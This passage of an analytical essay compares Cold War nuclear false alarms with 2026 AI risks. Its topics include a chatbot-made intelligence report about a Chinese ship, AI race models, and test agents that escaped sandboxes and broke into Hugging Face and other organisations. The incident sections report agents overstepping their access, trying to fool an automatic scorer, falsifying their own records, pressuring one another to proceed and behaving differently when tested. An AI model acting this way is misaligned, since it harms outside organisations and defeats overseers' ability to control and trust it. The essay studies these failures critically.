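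NSPM-11 requires systems in use to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and accountability to follow the constitutional chain of command, according to *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026). Anyone outside the government needs prior approval to disable or modify a system that American forces depend on. This stops a supplier from switching off a tool in wartime, but a supplier that found a dangerous fault would apparently also need approval before fixing it.

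### A Chinese ship and its invented cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, officers across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article published on 18 September, reported that the claim was false and had come from a chatbot. The article relies on unnamed sources for its account of the episode.

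An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs American commando forces, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it.

Some later accounts overstated the evidence. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the second claim to all four. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* called the components "nuclear arms". The title of The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's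 false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* is also misleading, since nobody had reported an attack.

CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear how the chatbot got the secret material. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* says the chatbot used intelligence held in government databases, while The Indian Express says the analyst supplied the intelligence. If the Romanian report is right, the analyst may never have read the evidence behind the answer.

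The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) carried the same defence. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. They wrote of a "potential" AI error, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* noted that the material they released did not independently establish one.

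Officials cancelled the operation before it began, so one source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a strong one. War would have required the boarding to go ahead, someone on the Chinese side to resist, and both governments to let the clash grow. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but a wider conflict only in the wrong circumstances.

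American intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces tracked the ship for weeks, and inspectors in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The danger in 2026 was probably greater, because American forces were already at war in the region and were preparing an armed boarding.

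### How a guess became a report

The analyst's second use of AI hid the weakness of the first. Commanders trust a standard intelligence report because they assume someone has checked its contents. This one looked like any other, so its format made the contents seem confirmed without adding any evidence. In June 1980, a check number calculated too late in NORAD's message system would have had the same defect, because it would have certified a message that was already false.

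Suppose 10 of every 100 such claims are true. Each claim still has only a 10 per cent chance of being true after fifty officers have read only the polished reports. If someone checks the manifests and exposes nine in ten of the false claims, 10 true claims and 9 false ones remain. Each remaining claim then has about a 53 per cent chance of being true, which is still weak evidence for an armed boarding.

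Officials examined the real report closely only shortly before the operation. The public doesn't know what made them look or what evidence they compared it with. According to TechRadar, nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, came earlier. This makes the episode weaker evidence of resilience than the false warning of November 1979, when officers checked the satellite data within a minute.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI. The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used its service GenAI.mil, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months. CNN's sources did not connect that service with the ship, but with so many prompts, even rare errors could add up.

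The rates in this example are invented. If 1 in 10,000 of 30 million prompts concerns something that could lead to an operation, there will be 3,000 such prompts. If 1 per cent of the answers to them are badly wrong and analysts catch 99 per cent of the errors, a false report will reach commanders about once every 17 months. If analysts in a hurry catch only 95 per cent, a false report will get through about every three months. Știrile ProTV reports that some experienced intelligence officials, including supporters of AI, think AI has put pressure on analysts to work faster. One source also said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere.

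### Whether a person in the loop is enough

People took part at every stage of the ship episode. An analyst asked the question and sent out the answer, commanders decided to act on it, and someone stopped the operation. Human judgement helped in the end, but a rule that only required human involvement would have been satisfied from the start. One of CNN's sources complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent mistaken killings.

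Psychologists call this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it wrongly told them to act, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

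Trained officers might do better than students. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from AI. Excessive trust was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew more. That fits a worry among CNN's sources that young analysts, who were used to these tools, questioned them too little. Using a chatbot every day may not teach people when to doubt its answers.

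Pavel Podvig similarly concludes from the Soviet false alarms that procedures and assumptions matter more than the presence of a person. By this argument, the popular focus on Petrov's character overlooks the Soviet habit of distrusting the equipment and waiting for more evidence. The American alert of 3 June 1980 also supports Podvig's conclusion, because SAC's duty officer was involved in the decision but still alerted the bombers, as his instructions required.

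Staff at Soviet command centres ignored a false alert order in the mid-1970s, which shows that people can sometimes compensate for a bad rule. It helps if they have a reason to suspect the machine and a way to check it.

In the ship case, a useful rule would have required the analyst to label the chatbot's claim and attach the original evidence. Commanders would then have known what to check before sending up aircraft. But according to The Indian Express, agencies use different systems under different rules.

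Checking also takes skilled people. The senators' letter cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, Iran, an error that can happen without a chatbot making anything up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

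Asking a second agency to review the evidence may help less than it appears to. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay on the risk that several agencies rely on the same AI models and overlapping data. Their agreement would then add little evidence, just as backup warning lines add little protection if they all run through one relay station.

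### The case for better processing

AI could also make false warnings rarer. In 1980 NORAD's officers had to dismiss thousands of harmless sensor indications, and a program that recognised these more accurately would have left them more time for the rest. Software could have detected at once that the command posts' screens did not match.

In the earlier hypothetical example of a single sensor, about 1 warning in 1,000 was genuine. If better processing cut false warnings by 90% without missing more attacks, that share would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 100.

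Officers would also notice the improvement and trust the system more. With a tenth as many false warnings, the danger from them would fall unless officers became at least ten times as likely to believe each one. Nobody knows how quickly their trust would grow. No recording of a real nuclear missile attack exists, so designers would have to train the program on test launches and simulations. The system might therefore perform best on the routine cases that officers already handle well.

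### AI models in simulated crises

Some researchers have instead tested AI at the advice stage, by asking language models what a government should do. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. An office's choice of model could therefore affect how aggressive the advice it receives is.

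In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. No model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when it faced a deadline.

These results do not show how likely an AI adviser would be to cause a nuclear war. The models were playing a game with no real casualties, and different rules or instructions might have changed their choices. Human players might also have escalated under the same rules. The experiments did not test the arrangement governments have promised, in which an official can compare a model's advice with other evidence and reject it.

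The effect of deadlines deserves further testing with people in that role, because launch under attack would also give a President only minutes to decide. An official deciding that quickly might not have time to check a model's advice, even if the evidence were on the next screen.

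## 2018 to 2026: the comparison with one's own AI systems

AI systems can also do harm without an official acting on their advice. Since 2018 several writers have argued that fear of a rival's AI may lead a state or company to give too little weight to the danger from its own. In this comparison, a rival's AI corresponds to a deliberate attack, and the risk that a developer's own AI will cause an accident or escape its control corresponds to the risk from a nation's own command and control systems.

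### From military accidents to loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made the argument about military technology in general in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to want better technology than its opponents, mainly that superiority deters them. But he wrote that deterrence is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". He expected the American national security establishment to lose control of what it created "on a number of occasions".

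Danzig also stressed, more than Cold War critics had, that new technology soon spreads to other countries, which may spend less on safety, and that an escaped virus, biological or digital, crosses borders. He thought that nobody could estimate these risks reliably and that keeping humans in the loop gave little protection. He wanted the military to shift some effort from preparing for malice to preparing for accidents, and to agree with opponents on ways to report them.

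Paul Scharre, who directed the institute's technology programme, applied the argument to AI. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he weighed the advantage of weapons that react faster than people against the danger of losing control of them. A year later he wrote in Foreign Affairs, in an article that CNAS (2019) excerpted, that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that an AI arms race existed but warned that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

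The missile gap shows that this can happen. Fear of the gap helped lead SAC to keep armed bombers in the air, which created a real danger at home, and SAC continued the flights for years after the gap had proved imaginary.

Scharre wrote in 2019 that there was no need to fear a robot uprising, because the real threat would come from humans. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung took the opposite view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI.

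The last danger is only partly new, though they call it new. A government also lost control of its own systems when a bomber caught fire over Greenland and when NORAD's screens showed a false attack. The new part is that an AI might resist the people trying to stop it.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks, but China was not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as saying that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is limited evidence of what a secretive government intends. As they point out, AI is harder to count than missiles, so an exaggerated estimate of a rival's progress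 may last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

### How a race makes teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

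A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1, an attitude close to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A larger μ means skill counts for more in the race and skipping precautions counts for less.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/2 on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

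*s* × *e* / μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ / 2*e* (or 1, if this comes to more than 1)

With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each of the two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With μ = 2, both teams take full precautions. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by taking extra risk, and *s* = μ / (5*e*). With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent instead of zero.

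When the teams know each other's capabilities, the team in front needs to be only fast enough to make chasing it pointless. Suppose it leads by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and it chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its rival could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival does not chase. The leader runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If it led by only 0.1, it would have to cut its safety to 0.2, raising the risk to 80 per cent.

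The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But under their own formulas, seeing the rival's progress makes the race safer when skipping precautions gives a large advantage and enmity is moderate, as the last two rows show. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes big risks in case its rival is stronger. If it can see that the rival is also weak and some way behind, it has less need to take risks.

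When skill matters more than skipping precautions, the race is more dangerous if teams can see each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability skips many precautions only if it is weak, and weak teams then rarely win. Teams that can see each other may still find that they are almost level, which gives each a reason to skip precautions to get ahead. Openness between AI developers could therefore help or hurt, depending on how much speed they gain by skipping precautions.

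The teams in this model judge the risk of disaster correctly and still accept it. A separate argument is that fear of a rival makes people discount the danger, which would add to the risk. If the two teams in the top row, who know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both underestimate the chance of disaster by a fifth, the real chance rises from 0 to 25 per cent. The increase is so large partly because, with these figures, both teams were already close to cutting safety.

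The model assumes that every precaution slows development and that the race has a single finish. Some precautions cause very little delay, and whether developers take those is a better test of neglect.

### Agents under test reach real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws. It ran them as agents, which could run programs and use tools to complete a task. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated computer meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it builds into its public products to measure the models' full abilities.

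According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Nobody had directed them to do this.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared service as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

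Impossible tasks contributed to this. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which probably had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says one main reason was to look up solutions. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had read that the scorer would also check their methods. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check them, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

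OpenAI had several warnings. A team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day. NORAD had taken a similar risk in June 1980, when it tried to reproduce a fault while its lines to the other command posts were still live.

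Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and was told that the company had already cancelled them.

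Anthropic, a rival developer, began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that a "configuration error" had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

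Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that rate understates the risk from the models. Only runs accidentally connected to the internet could have reached a real organisation, and the rate among those must have been higher.

### The same kind of failure as in 1979

In November 1979 a simulated attack also crossed from a test into a live system. The table compares the two kinds of failure.

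| | NORAD, 1979 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crossed over | Simulated missile data | Agents taking a hacking test | Agents taking hacking tests |
| How | Never fully explained | Agents broke through the barrier | People had left a connection open |
| How people found out | Officers checked satellites and radars | Hugging Face found an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Anthropic searched old records |
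| Time to find out | Six to eight minutes | Nine days from the start of the main intrusion | About three months for the earliest case |

Anthropic's incidents are the closer match to 1979, because in both cases a test ran on equipment with a connection it should not have had. Removing the connection solves that problem. OpenAI's case is harder to fix, because its agents attacked the barrier and found a second way through after engineers had closed the first. Showing that software has no unknown flaws is much harder than proving that two computers share no cable.

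The delays are more worrying than the escapes. NORAD's officers were already watching independent sensors. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

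Even so, this is good evidence that OpenAI neglected a danger from its own systems. It had a reason to switch off safeguards that would have stopped its models from showing what they could do, but it could have monitored the models without spoiling the measurement. Monitoring, like the improved switches that the American military was slow to put into its older bombs, was a known and fairly cheap remedy, though it does use computing capacity.

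But neglect does not prove that fear of rivals caused it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood of the threat at the time. NORAD's staff had asked for a separate test computer before 1979 and were told there was no money. Organisations can overlook a danger because they are thrifty or busy, or because it has not hurt them yet. Competition makes each of these more likely, but all of them can occur without it.

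### Rivalry and the decision to pause

Fear of rivals is easier to find in what governments say about slowing down. Rendall and colleagues cite President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. When calls for a slowdown grew in September 2026, Trump played them down. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had supported actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

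These statements show that officials and executives use a rival as a reason to keep going, but not how they weighed the danger from their own systems. They could have considered that danger carefully and still decided that losing to China would be worse. Rendall and colleagues come closer to showing neglect when they write that the administration has shown little concern for whether very advanced AI would follow human intentions. They add that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting AI chips, including to China.

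Some companies did pause training in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a central kind of training, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Axios reported that OpenAI was also delaying the release of Astra, its next model. Anthropic temporarily halted some training too, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

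So the two companies paused despite their rivalry. But both did so after embarrassing incidents and within weeks of each other, which probably reduced what each stood to lose by pausing. A harder test would be whether a company pauses over a danger only it knows about while a competitor is about to overtake it.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff are also now supposed to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. SAC's old rule, by contrast, was to alert crews on any indication, because it might have lost its bombers by waiting. A developer that stops a test by mistake loses some time and computing power, so AI developers can be much more cautious than nuclear commanders could.

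### Time, secrecy and shared safeguards

The incidents of 2026 do not support a close comparison between the time pressure on AI developers and that on nuclear commanders. The main intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about three days, many times longer than a warhead's flight, and people could have stopped it if they had been watching. AI developers are under pressure over months, as they decide how much testing to finish before a release. That may change as agents work faster, and OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

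The comparison holds better for safeguards that fail together. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and away from each other, but these seemingly separate protections both depended on one shared software service. This was a common-cause failure, like the failure of the warning lines that all ran through one relay station. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

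The agents were also poor checks on each other. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A fellow agent then sent it a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as permission. In a nuclear force, a second officer is useful because he may judge differently and has his own duty to refuse, but hundreds of copies of one model are likely to have the same weaknesses.

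The AI companies were less secretive than the Cold War militaries. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after establishing it, though Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and might have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive, because the two organisations it reached did not know that anyone had broken in. Sagan's account of the false warnings of October 1962 did not appear until 31 years later.

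Outside investigators still depended on the companies. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, could publish only what OpenAI did not redact, and had to rely on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read much of the material. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It was satisfied that, apart from what its report noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that, when editing, it took account of the risk that developers might stop inviting investigators, whereas Congress's auditors did not need NORAD to invite them back.

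METR has since asked for deeper access in such investigations, including the ability to run the models and interview staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### A system that may hide what it is doing

The faulty chip of 1980 produced false numbers, but it did not try to avoid discovery. In 2026 METR found that the agents had extensively researched how to change their own records. About 7 per cent of the records it examined contained small passages that an agent had falsified. The agents did this to fool the automatic scorer, and METR's findings do not show that they were plotting against OpenAI's staff. But the staff would have relied on the same records to find out what had happened.

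Engineers learn whether a system is safe mainly by testing it, and tests are less reliable when the system can recognise them. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's own safety document for Astra, among other sources, as evidence that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. If one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes it nine times in ten, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models also recognise the test four times in five and behave well when they do, that chance rises to about 8 per cent, which is hardly better than the 10 per cent chance without a test.

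Nuclear weapons worked no better in tests because they were being tested, and the designers of the improved switches relied on this. They could crash or burn a weapon's parts as often as they liked and trust the results. An AI system may behave better when it is being watched, so the nuclear comparison may make AI look safer than it is.

AI developers still have one advantage over nuclear commanders. They run enormous numbers of tests and could count both attempts and failures, as the Navy did with landings on the carrier Enterprise. They could then learn from small failures before a large one occurs. To do so, they have to review the records, which Anthropic did only after OpenAI's incident, and the lessons have to hold for new models. Developers may replace a model with a more capable one within months, whereas a carrier's landing gear changes slowly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem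 is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests.

Authority over AI is also more divided. A President could order SAC to take nuclear weapons off its airborne bombers, and McNamara did so within days of the Thule crash. Several private companies now make comparable decisions about AI. Each has its own investors and rivals, and none can order the others to stop. In the race model, more competitors usually mean more danger.

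There is also no agreed measure of how much harm from AI would be acceptable. The Army's table of tolerable nuclear accidents in the 1950s rested on strange reasoning, but engineers could design to its numbers and critics could dispute them. For AI, people disagree about what to count. The break-in at Hugging Face did real but limited harm, while Rendall and colleagues are concerned about human extinction. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk of extinction or that it poses none.

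### The case that falling behind is worse

The best argument for racing is that one developer slowing down on its own may not make anyone safer. If the United States had grounded its armed bombers in 1961, it would have reduced its own risk of an accident without making Soviet accidents more likely. With very advanced AI, however, a careful developer that slows down may let a careless one finish first, which would expose everyone to the careless developer's mistakes.

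Suppose a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first and a 5 per cent risk of causing a disaster if it does. Its rival has a 20 per cent chance of finishing first and a 20 per cent risk of causing a disaster if it does.

| What the developers do | Careful developer finishes first | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
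| Only the careful one slows down | 40% | 2% | 20% | 12.8% |
| Both slow down | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Both race, but share safety methods | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

Slowing down unilaterally is the worst choice in this example, although it cuts the careful developer's own risk by more than half. The table also leaves out what the rival might do if it succeeded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Others worry that it could find and destroy an opponent's missile submarines, whose ability to survive an attack made it safe to wait during a nuclear false alarm. Someone who believes this has a much stronger case for haste than SAC had, since American submarines would have survived a Soviet first strike.

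The conclusion depends on whether the rival would keep racing. If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, the competitor in the second row may not exist, and an American race might create it. If the rival would respond to restraint by holding back too, the third row is the right comparison. Rendall and colleagues also point to the option in the last row, which requires no trust. No country wants its rival to lose control of an AI, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing it. The United States shared information about permissive action links with the Soviet Union for a similar reason.

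Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger from American systems was that a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it for extra safety work when the time came. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes both that China would not start a war to prevent American success and that Washington would use the time for safety.

The Cold War gives some reason for the second doubt. Once the missile gap had disappeared, the U.S. government could have used that margin to take nuclear weapons off the airborne bombers, but it waited until 1968. OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that a leading developer can give up some speed for safety, but OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company.
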